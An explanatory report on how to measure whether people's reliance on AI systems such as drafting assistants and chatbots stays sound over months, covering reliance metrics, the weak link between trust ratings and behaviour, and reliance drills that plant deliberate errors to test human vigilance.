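# Testing whether people's reliance on an AI system stays sound over time

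## What sound reliance means and how it is counted

Reliance on an AI system is what a person does with its output, whether they follow, check, change or reject it. Researchers have studied how people rely on autopilots, alarms and computer advice since the 1980s. The same questions now arise with software that drafts letters, reads scans and gives advice on debts or marriages. Most experiments look at one-off encounters with a system that stays the same. Ordinary use goes on for months, during which both the system and the person may change. No established protocol fully covers how to test whether reliance stays sound over that time, so a test has to borrow from several lines of research.

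Suppose a doctor has used an AI assistant for six months to draft replies to patients' emails, which she can edit or send unchanged. In the first weeks she rewrote about half of the drafts. Now she changes one in twenty and spends a few seconds on most of the others. The drafting assistant comes from a hypothetical scenario in Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*; the six months and the editing rates are invented for illustration. She may have good reason to edit less, because the drafts have improved or she has learned which emails the assistant handles well. She may also have stopped checking drafts that are as faulty as before. Her record of edits would be the same either way, so someone has to find out how often the drafts are right, what she would have written herself, and whether she still catches the bad ones.

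### Trust, reliance and dependence

Asking the doctor how far she trusts the assistant would measure her trust, not her reliance. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They defined reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to action, but other things can intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best course.

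Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up because the person has lost the skill or habit of working unaided, or no longer has alternatives. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes over-reliance, a failure of judgement in one instance, from "overdependence", a pattern in which the machine's output replaces a person's own judgement and learning. Each can occur without the other. If the doctor approves one bad draft, she has over-relied once but may still write excellent replies unaided. A colleague who has not written a reply alone for a year, and no longer could, depends on the assistant even if every draft so far has been right.

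Ibrahim and colleagues accept that growing slow at mental arithmetic does people little harm, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and which people use for reasoning, writing and judgement all at once.

### Misuse and disuse

The idea of appropriate reliance comes from work on industrial automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (over-reliance) from disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped). They linked misuse to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers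 and lost much of their benefit.

Appropriate reliance on AI advice means following it when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following advice one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice one should have followed. "Should" can mean several things in these definitions, and counting cases requires choosing one meaning.

### First judgement, advice, final judgement

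The simplest count is the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Schemmer and colleagues object that this cannot show whether the advice influenced people or just matched what they would have decided anyway. If the doctor would have written the same thing without the draft, her approval doesn't show whether she relied on it. They therefore adopted a sequence from older research on human advisers. The person commits to an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer.

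Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice agree, and Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, since an observer cannot tell whom the person relied on. The other four combinations supply two fractions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right.
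- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose a person works through several hundred cases in this way and initially disagrees with the AI in 50. In 40 of these, the person is wrong and the AI is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 30, so RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75. In the other 10, the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps their answer in 4, so RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. This person is fairly good at accepting correct advice but poor at rejecting wrong advice.

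Neither fraction is much use alone, because someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who ignores the AI scores a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both alongside a cruder measure, the switch fraction, which divides all switches to the AI's answer by all initial disagreements. In the worked example the switch fraction is 36/50, or 0.72, even though six of those 36 switches were from a right answer to a wrong one.

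The example also shows how advice can help a person who still uses it badly. On the 50 disagreements the person alone would have been right 10 times. With the AI the person was right 34 times, a large gain, but the AI alone would have been right 40 times. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a stricter standard, on which the person and the AI together must outperform either one alone. To beat the AI, the person has to rescue more wrong cases than they spoil right ones:

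RSR × (cases first right, AI wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases first wrong, AI right)

Here the comparison is 4 against 10. Even with a perfect RSR, the person would only have matched the AI, because they refused good advice ten times. Cases where the person and the AI initially agree do not change the comparison, as long as the person keeps the shared answer.

Schemmer and colleagues measured both fractions in a study of 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% in the first group and 38.9% in the second, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR barely differed, at 71.9% and 69.5%. Neither group became reliably more accurate than it had been without the AI, so neither showed appropriate reliance by the researchers' standard.

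The researchers had also picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time, although the underlying classifier was 86% accurate. This gave them plenty of cases in which to observe RSR, whereas everyday use produces very few. If an AI errs in 5 cases out of 100 and the person would have got 3 of those right, it takes more than 300 cases to collect ten for the RSR denominator. Even then, the 95% confidence interval around 4 out of 10 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.69, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.30 between spring and autumn would be very weak evidence that reliance had changed. The scarcity of usable cases is a good reason to use planted faults, which are errors put into the AI's output on purpose.

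Combining everything into one score avoids the small numbers, but the score can rise simply because people follow more of the advice from a system that is mostly right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

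### Better alone?

Hunter and colleagues instead use the person's unaided work as the standard. They define a person as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve more effectively on their own. Anyone applying this definition must first decide what "more effectively" means, for instance how much accuracy a person may give up for a quicker answer.

In the worked example, the two approaches agree about the six bad switches, provided the first answer is a fair sign of what the person would have done alone. They differ when the person does not know the answer either. Suppose a patient asks the doctor about an unusual pair of drugs, and the AI's draft wrongly describes the combination as safe. The doctor also believes it is safe and would have written the same reply, so she sends the draft. She over-relied on the ordinary definition, because she followed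 advice she should have rejected. She did not over-rely on Hunter and colleagues' definition, because she would have done no better alone. RSR excludes the case because she and the AI agreed from the start.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. A draft may be correct but thin when the doctor, who knows the patient, would have written a correct and much more useful reply. Using the draft counts as appropriate reliance because the draft is correct, but it also counts as over-reliance in Hunter and colleagues' sense if her practice values the fuller reply enough.

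Their definition suits an employer who wants to know whether the AI is making a particular person's work worse, but it is less suitable over long periods. As the doctor's own skill fades, there are fewer problems that she would solve better alone, so there are fewer occasions on which she can count as over-reliant, and there could be none if she forgets how to do the job. RSR has a related weakness, because its denominator includes fewer cases as a person's first answers get worse. Both measures need an unaided baseline, which records how well the person does comparable work without the AI. The first answer in the three-step sequence is only a rough substitute, since people who know that advice is coming may not try as hard.

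Whether reliance is sound also depends on what the person could have known. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that "appropriate reliance" has become an overloaded term and propose splitting it into outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. An example that Schemmer and colleagues take from earlier automation research shows why the split might help. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, always following the machine looks like the appropriate policy, though it will occasionally lead the person into an error. An outcome-based grade would count that error as over-reliance, even though the person followed the best policy they could, unless something in the case revealed the error. Schemmer and colleagues make a similar point by separating systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random ones, which they cannot. A missed fault is therefore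 weak evidence against the doctor unless she had some way to catch it.

### Unsettled labels and open-ended answers

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that researchers have no single definition of appropriate trust and repeatedly confuse it with appropriate reliance. The confusion is old. By their account, an early study defined "trust calibration" as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability.

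Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and sorted them by three views. Ten used the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice. Ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues, built on RAIR and RSR. Two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The same behaviour can receive quite different labels:

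| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | RAIR and RSR view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

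The doctor's mistake about the two drugs belongs in the top row. The third row can mislead anyone comparing studies, because "over-reliance" there means something that is acceptable under the other two views. A report that over-reliance rose by ten points means almost nothing until the reader knows which cases were counted. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that researchers had largely neglected both reliance that changes over time and generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

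All three views require an answer that is right or wrong and a point at which the person accepts or rejects it. Conversations with language models often have neither. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who asks a model for help choosing between two options. The model may argue for both or decline to recommend either. The user may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion, which makes it hard to say whether they relied on it. In a long conversation, the model can also influence the user early on by how it frames the problem, without giving any identifiable advice to accept or reject. Personal and moral questions may also have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out.

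Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements, including measuring how much of the model's text survives into the final version and tracking whether people check sources. The amount of surviving text cannot settle the doctor's case, because people edit lightly both when a draft is good and when they read it carelessly. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging by results, if necessary days or weeks later, and counting people as over-reliant if they relied on the model and did not get the outcome they wanted. This gives the tester something to observe when there is no answer key, but it lets luck affect the score. Someone who took sensible career advice and joined a firm that then collapsed would wrongly count as over-reliant.

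Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, replace a single scale from too little to too much reliance with four types: strategic (planned use with checking), instrumental (handing over small surface tasks), dependent (handing over the whole job, including the ideas) and dialogic (working the text out in conversation). In their survey of 382 undergraduates at one American university, critical evaluation of the AI's output and dependent reliance were distinct traits, so a low score on one does not necessarily mean a high score on the other. However, their 20-item questionnaire records what students report about their habits, while reliance is a matter of what people do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) instead links people's recorded interactions with a model to measurements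 of their over-reliance, and identifies five patterns of behaviour that correspond to it.

A reasonable compromise for a test that runs over months is to use RAIR and RSR for the parts of an answer that someone can check, such as a dose, a filing deadline or a quoted source, and the looser measures for the rest.

### A working definition

Appropriate reliance describes a single case or a batch of cases, but a person who uses an AI system for a year needs more than appropriate reliance in one batch. From here on, sound reliance means reliance that follows the AI's actual reliability as it changes, changes when evidence counts against it, and leaves people able to notice failure and carry on. This is a working definition, assembled for this report from the strands above, and no established protocol tests for all of it.

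The first requirement, that reliance change with the system's reliability, adapts Lee and See's "temporal specificity", which is how closely trust tracks changes in what a machine can do. The second, that reliance give way to evidence, builds on RAIR and RSR. These count a person's readiness to change a wrong answer and keep a right one, and the requirement extends this to evidence from any source. The third, that a person be able to notice failure and carry on, addresses the concern of Ibrahim and colleagues about overdependence, which neither RAIR nor RSR can detect. A person can meet any two of these requirements and fail the other.

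Suppose the doctor's assistant improves a great deal in its fourth month, and she keeps rewriting every draft because of mistakes it made in its first month. Nobody has told her about the change, so she hasn't ignored any evidence, and she can work without the assistant. But her reliance on it hasn't changed with its reliability.

Another example is a man who has asked a chatbot about his finances since January and has usually followed its advice. In the autumn, it gives him a filing deadline that contradicts a letter from the tax office. He sees the conflict and could complete the return without help. But he relies on the chatbot's date despite this evidence against it, because the chatbot has usually been right.

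In a final example, an analyst accepts an AI system's summaries when they are right and corrects them when a colleague shows her a mistake. Her RAIR and RSR are high all year, but when the service goes down for two days before a deadline, she finds that she can no longer write the summary herself.

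## Why a single trust rating cannot answer the question

Suppose two doctors at the same practice have each used the drafting assistant for six months. Both rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7, and each sent 95 of their last 100 drafts unchanged. Dr Shah has learned that the assistant makes mistakes when a patient's dose has recently changed. Five of her drafts were for such patients, all five were wrong, and she corrected them. Dr Lund also received five wrong drafts, but he has stopped checking and sent all five unchanged. He edited five other drafts, which were already correct, only to soften their tone.

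Neither the rating nor the acceptance rate distinguishes the two doctors, but other observations would. A colleague who compared the drafts with the patients' records would find that Shah caught five faults out of five and Lund caught none. If twice as many drafts about doses were wrong next month, Shah's edits should roughly double while Lund's stayed at about five. If the supplier fixed the problem, Shah's edits should eventually fall. Some tests would distinguish them less well. Both might miss a wrong appointment date planted in a routine letter, because Shah has learned where to look and may read everything else as quickly as Lund does. A week without the assistant might also show no difference, if both can still write a good letter.

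Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may also report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without properly assessing its advice.

### How far ratings match behaviour

Researchers usually express the link between trust ratings and reliance as a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Patton (2023) collected such correlations from earlier experiments on automation in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, which uses the word "dependence" for reliance. Their weighted average was 0.15. If both measures are normally distributed, the more trusting of two people picked at random relies more on the automation about 55% of the time. Individual correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.71, and one study of six people produced both the 0.71 and a −0.16.

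Trust was more closely related to checking. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less often, with an average correlation of −0.31 across only two small studies. It is unclear whether the same holds for chatbots. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the research it reviews never directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use, where a user can look up a fact in seconds.

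The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also covers experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A company that improved its assistant and then surveyed its staff could therefore overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

Even a fairly strong correlation between trust and reliance may be a poor guide to individuals. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on fact-checking with AI in which two groups saw different kinds of explanation and a third saw none. Trust correlated 0.425 with following the AI's advice when the groups were pooled, but the correlation was negative within each group, and clearly negative in two of them.

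People also rely on systems for reasons unrelated to trust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, partly because they found it socially easier to approach than a human expert. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators completed four five-minute trials in a simulator. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when they were busier. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use.

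People can rate an assistant poorly and still follow it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model and told them the right answer after each one. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it still persuaded 61% of these students to switch to its answer, though they later put their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the fifth question was one that the student had been especially unsure about, and the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. The students also gave their ratings after learning the fifth answer, so the ratings may not match their opinion of the model when they switched.

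### When the advice gets worse and then recovers

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tracked ratings and performance together while the quality of advice changed. Its four experiments, two in a laboratory and two online, had 131 participants in total. Participants sorted images into two categories, using either geometric shapes with hidden rules or real and AI-generated pictures. They first sorted 216 images alone. In a later session, they sorted the same kind of material with advice that was presented as coming from an AI but had been generated by the researchers.

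The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the study, using a single seven-point question for each.

The ratings barely changed after the first fall in accuracy, although the share of wrong advice had risen from 10% to 25%. They changed clearly only after the blocks at 60% and 45% accuracy. Participants had seen just 24 images at the 75% level when they gave the second rating, so a longer period at that level might have had more effect. Even so, a tester who relied on ratings would at first have missed a large increase in errors.

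Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a score for how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 is guesswork and higher is better. It fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was bad, and returned to about 2.0 when good advice came back. Trust ratings also changed after the bad advice, but the direction is unclear because the paper's abstract describes trust as rising and its results section describes it as falling. Unlike performance, the ratings did not recover, and stayed near their changed level through the last 72 images.

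Worse advice would lower d′ for anyone who kept following it as before, so the fall in d′ doesn't show that people changed how they relied on the advice. But the return to 2.0 suggests that they were using good advice about as well as they had at the start. Peters and Scharlau had expected that practice with bad advice would teach participants to reject errors, so that they would do better afterwards than before, but this did not happen.

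The researchers also tested whether a warning helps. Half the conditions used neutral instructions. In the other half, participants were told that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warning did not improve performance. Compared with working alone, people gained 0.85 in d′ with the warning and 0.89 without it. Warned participants benefited slightly less from right advice, and any protection against wrong advice could have been due to chance. Peters and Scharlau compare the warning to chatbot disclaimers, but they note that in another study, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout did reduce over-reliance.

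All this happened in a sitting with low stakes, so it says little about what six months of use would do.

### Two weeks with gig drivers

*Missing Pieces*, a field study by Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), lasted longer and involved people's own income. The researchers gave 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers were to use it on seven days within two weeks, and 33 finished. Each driver saw one of four versions: a single estimate for the week, an estimate for each day, a range from pessimistic to optimistic, or the same range with more cautious wording.

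After each day's driving, participants answered three questions about trust and said how much they intended to rely on the tool the next day. Trust did not predict reliance (p = 0.389), but drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it. The version with daily estimates and the version with cautious ranges had the lowest trust scores, at 3.08 and 2.77 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for the plain weekly estimate. Yet both had reliance scores of about 0.59, compared with 0.32 for the plain version. Only the differences in reliance were statistically significant.

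These results are weaker evidence of a gap than they first seem. Chen and colleagues counted a driver as relying on the tool if the driver planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. Drivers who dropped out therefore counted as not relying on it, and the score did not measure whether drivers worked the recommended hours. In interviews, some drivers said they planned their day around the schedule while others treated it as a reference, yet both groups could receive the same score. The analysis also controlled for whether drivers thought the estimates were accurate. That belief raised their trust, so controlling for it may have hidden some of trust's influence.

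The study shows that a tool can keep its users without getting a higher trust rating, but not whether those users were right to keep using it, because nobody knows what a driver would have earned by working different hours.

### Is trust the wrong thing to measure?

That missing comparison is close to the centre of the argument in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* by Benk and Sokol (2026). They imagine a hiker at a fork in foggy weather, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker trusted it, but neither fact settles whether the hiker decided well. Waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience might have been better.

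Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, the options and their possible consequences are known or knowable. In a "large-world" problem, some of them cannot be known, and the person may not be sure what they want. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only if there is a right answer to compare the advice with, the standard for judging the advice stays the same, and the options and goals are already settled. Large-world problems can fail all three conditions. For example, someone who spends months discussing a career change with a chatbot may come to want something different because of those conversations, which changes the standard for judging the advice.

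They argue that trust calibration needs more than better mathematics, because existing formal models require the person's goals and the value of each outcome to be known, and in a large world this knowledge is missing.

This is a good argument against scoring a decision about marriage or a career like a diagnosis from an X-ray. It applies to RAIR and RSR as much as to ratings, since both fractions need a right answer. But many large-world decisions contain small-world parts. The hiker's tool could be wrong about the length of the path, and a chatbot that discusses a career change could be wrong about a notice period or a pension rule. A tester can still check whether people notice such errors. Benk and Sokol would judge the rest by whether the person framed the problem well and chose a suitable strategy, but they offer no measure of either. They also admit that people find it hard to call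 a decision good when it ends in a head injury.

Their argument also does not explain what went wrong with the two doctors. Dosing is about as small-world as a problem gets, yet the rating did not distinguish Shah from Lund.

In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues object to judging medical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP). Clinicians often accept part of a recommendation, so a yes-or-no count misses much of what they do. Experiments may show the AI's advice at a different point than it would appear on a ward, and leave out the rest of the clinician's job. A wrong diagnosis that "misleads" a doctor in an experiment might in practice prompt a further test that helps the patient. Clinicians also use AI in ways nobody planned, such as showing its explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

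The first objection can be met fairly simply by scoring each claim in a draft separately instead of the whole draft. The point about further tests is plausible, but Sivaraman and colleagues are arguing a position and present no new experiment to show how often wrong advice turns out to be useful. Someone running a long test could find out by recording what the clinician did next. The last objection is about the system's value. An AI system may be very useful for talking to colleagues while its user misses most of its errors, so evidence of its value cannot replace evidence about reliance. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep trust and reliance measures but have studies place them within clinicians' ordinary work, which suits a test that runs over months better than a laboratory one.

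### What a rating is good for

Ratings are quick to collect. The gig drivers' daily survey took under two and a half minutes in a pilot, and Peters and Scharlau chose single questions so that they could ask them repeatedly. Ratings are also informative. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on a validated three-question trust scale changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted how far people intended to rely on it. When Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment without telling students the right answers, ratings still reflected the assistant's quality to some extent, but the students' willingness to follow it did not. Records of behaviour are also incomplete, because a chat log shows what a user typed next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, leaves beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

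In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, participants' average trust correlated 0.37 with how often they accepted advice. On the same assumption as before, the more trusting of two participants would accept advice more often in about 62 of 100 pairs. Trust also correlated 0.38 with how much people improved when the advice was right, and −0.39 with the change in their performance when it was wrong, so more trusting people tended to gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. A trust rating gives a rough idea of how heavily someone relies on the AI, and so of who might suffer most if it got worse, but it doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

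Better wording can make a trust question more useful. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence modestly predicted reliance and the other kinds of trust did not, so a question about competence is probably better than one about warmth. It would be better still to ask people how often they think the AI is right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that judging whether trust fits a system requires independent evidence of how the system performs, and people's estimates can be compared directly with the AI's actual accuracy. Asking about accuracy instead of trust would lose little, because when 418 people judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), they hardly distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its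 accuracy.

Shah and Lund might both estimate that 95% of drafts are right. If asked separately about drafts that follow a change of dose, Shah would give a much lower figure and Lund probably would not. That difference would be a reason to check how each of them handles those drafts, since someone who knows where an AI fails may still miss its errors. A sudden change in someone's rating is also worth following up, but a steady rating is not reassuring, because the ratings moved little when the share of wrong advice more than doubled.

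## Setting up a test that runs for months

The reliance drill, which Hunter and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the closest thing to a published procedure for testing reliance at work. Someone discreetly puts a mistake into an AI system's output, and the user passes if they notice and reject it. The researchers compare the drill to simulated phishing, in which a company sends its staff fake scam emails to see who clicks.

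The drill was only a proposal, but an appendix sketches a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and a second would have AI advice. A third would have the same advice, plus one or two questions with deliberately wrong advice and feedback on how they handled it. No such trial seems to have appeared since. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar test for staff who review the work of AI agents at AI companies, and report that nobody has yet run one or made the results public. They point out that US regulators already require such tests in other fields. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process, alongside real patients' samples, test samples whose known results they aren't told.

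A test that lasts for months needs more than a single drill. The steps below combine the drill with methods from airport screening and phishing tests, but nobody has tried the whole combination. The tester names the human function to protect, measures the unaided baseline, chooses the faults, sets the schedule, decides who knows, limits the harm, and then debriefs the participants.

### What the person is there to do

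"Human oversight" is too vague to test without specifying which mistakes a person should catch and what information would reveal them. A test could measure whether the doctors who use the drafting assistant catch any dose that differs from the patient's record before the letter goes out, or whether the man who asks a chatbot about his finances checks every deadline against an official source before acting on it.

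The tester then has the same people do comparable work without the AI. Suppose a doctor writes 40 letters from stored cases and gets the dose right in 38 (95%). If she later misses three of ten wrong doses in the assistant's drafts, she is probably doing worse with wrong drafts than she would alone, which is what Hunter and colleagues mean by over-reliance. If she had got only 25 right alone, the same three misses might just reflect gaps in her knowledge.

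Researchers should measure the baseline before anything that might change people's behaviour. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, sent its first fake emails in January, before any training. A sound baseline is harder to get when people have already used an assistant for six months, because their unaided work may have declined. New recruits or a practice without the assistant can provide a rough comparison, but they will differ in other ways too.

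### Choosing the faults

A tester can edit the AI's output by hand or instruct the model to make a mistake. Hunter and colleagues expect the second method to be more practical on a large scale. Either way, an expert should check each fault before use, since a model told to make a small error may make a dangerous one or one that doesn't matter.

Hunter and colleagues advise against planting faults that are too obvious, but the faults must be serious enough to matter. If any fault would make the AI's answer worse than a person's own, even a small one is a fair test. If speed also matters, the faults should be bad enough to outweigh the time the AI saves. When nobody knows in advance how bad that is, the researchers suggest planting faults of varying severity. Missing an obvious fault is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one. A mixture also makes change easier to detect,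 because people might catch every obvious fault at both the start and the end of the test even if their checking had become much worse.

Planted faults also have to look like real ones, which has proved difficult at airports. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's belongings. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from a European airport and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. Screeners at the airport had caught 88% of the inserted images, but they may have recognised some as fakes, so their catch rate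 for real weapons could be lower.

Similarly, participants could recognize a wrong dose as planted if it appeared in an unusual format. Before the test begins, colleagues outside the test could try to sort planted faults from natural ones. If they do much better than chance, the planted faults need more work.

Some faults are also harder to spot than others. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023 in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on the link in an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. If the organisation had sent everyone the holiday email first and the password email last, its staff would have seemed to improve greatly. It avoided this by randomly dividing staff into groups that received the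 emails in different orders. Researchers running a reliance test can do the same by giving half the doctors one set of faults in spring and another in autumn, and reversing the order for the other half.

### How often to plant them

Hunter and colleagues give the example of planting a fault in one email in every thousand. This disturbs ordinary work very little, but people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, and 30% when targets appeared in 1% of trials.

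Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they would report one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true figure may be lower. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell targets from other items, as measured by d′. A doctor who has read hundreds of correct drafts may likewise stop only for a more glaring error. These comparisons involved visual search, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for someone reading a letter.

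Planting faults makes them more common, which can change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 25 of 250 ordinary trials. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. This raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%, and these students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. A later experiment suggested that they improved because targets seemed more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

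When students searched for either of two letters and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a test plants only wrong doses, doctors could therefore catch a growing share of them while missing as many wrong appointment dates as before. One precaution is to plant several kinds of fault and save one kind for the end of the test.

Frequent errors can also put people off using an AI system at all. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people a diagram-making AI with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, and found that people used it less when they saw more errors. But people may work harder when they expect errors. Harvard's D3 Institute describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs. Those who knew their AI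 was about 75% accurate outperformed those who knew theirs was about 85% accurate.

Planting errors matters more when the AI is rarely wrong on its own. Suppose each doctor receives 1,000 drafts a month, and the tester puts errors into five that were correct. If 50 drafts were already wrong, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, which nobody is likely to notice. If only one was already wrong, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, a sixfold increase.

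The tester can check whether planting faults keeps doctors alert by planting them all year for half the doctors and only in the first and last months for the other half. If the first group catches a larger share of the faults in the last month, the planting has probably had this effect.

Feedback during a measurement period can change how people respond, so it is best to hold it back until the period ends, unless someone could come to harm in the meantime. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every trial, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. But if doctors hear about only the planted faults, they may think faults are more common than they are.

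*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* offers a simple model for timing. Employees received at most one fake email a month and at most ten in the year, at random times and never with the same template twice. A reliance test can follow the same pattern, with more faults than the study had emails. The schedule also needs room for withdrawal tests and for any planned drop in the AI's reliability, which the tester uses to calculate a resilience score.

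### How many faults are enough?

In Hunter and colleagues' example, a person passes only if they report every mistake. This is too strict for a long test, because a doctor who catches 90% of faults still has a 41% chance of missing at least one of five. A single pass isn't very informative either, since someone who passes once may fail later. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of staff clicked on a phishing link in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked on at least one.

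Estimating a catch rate is better, but it takes more faults than one might expect. If a doctor catches eight faults out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so she might be missing more than half of all faults or hardly any.

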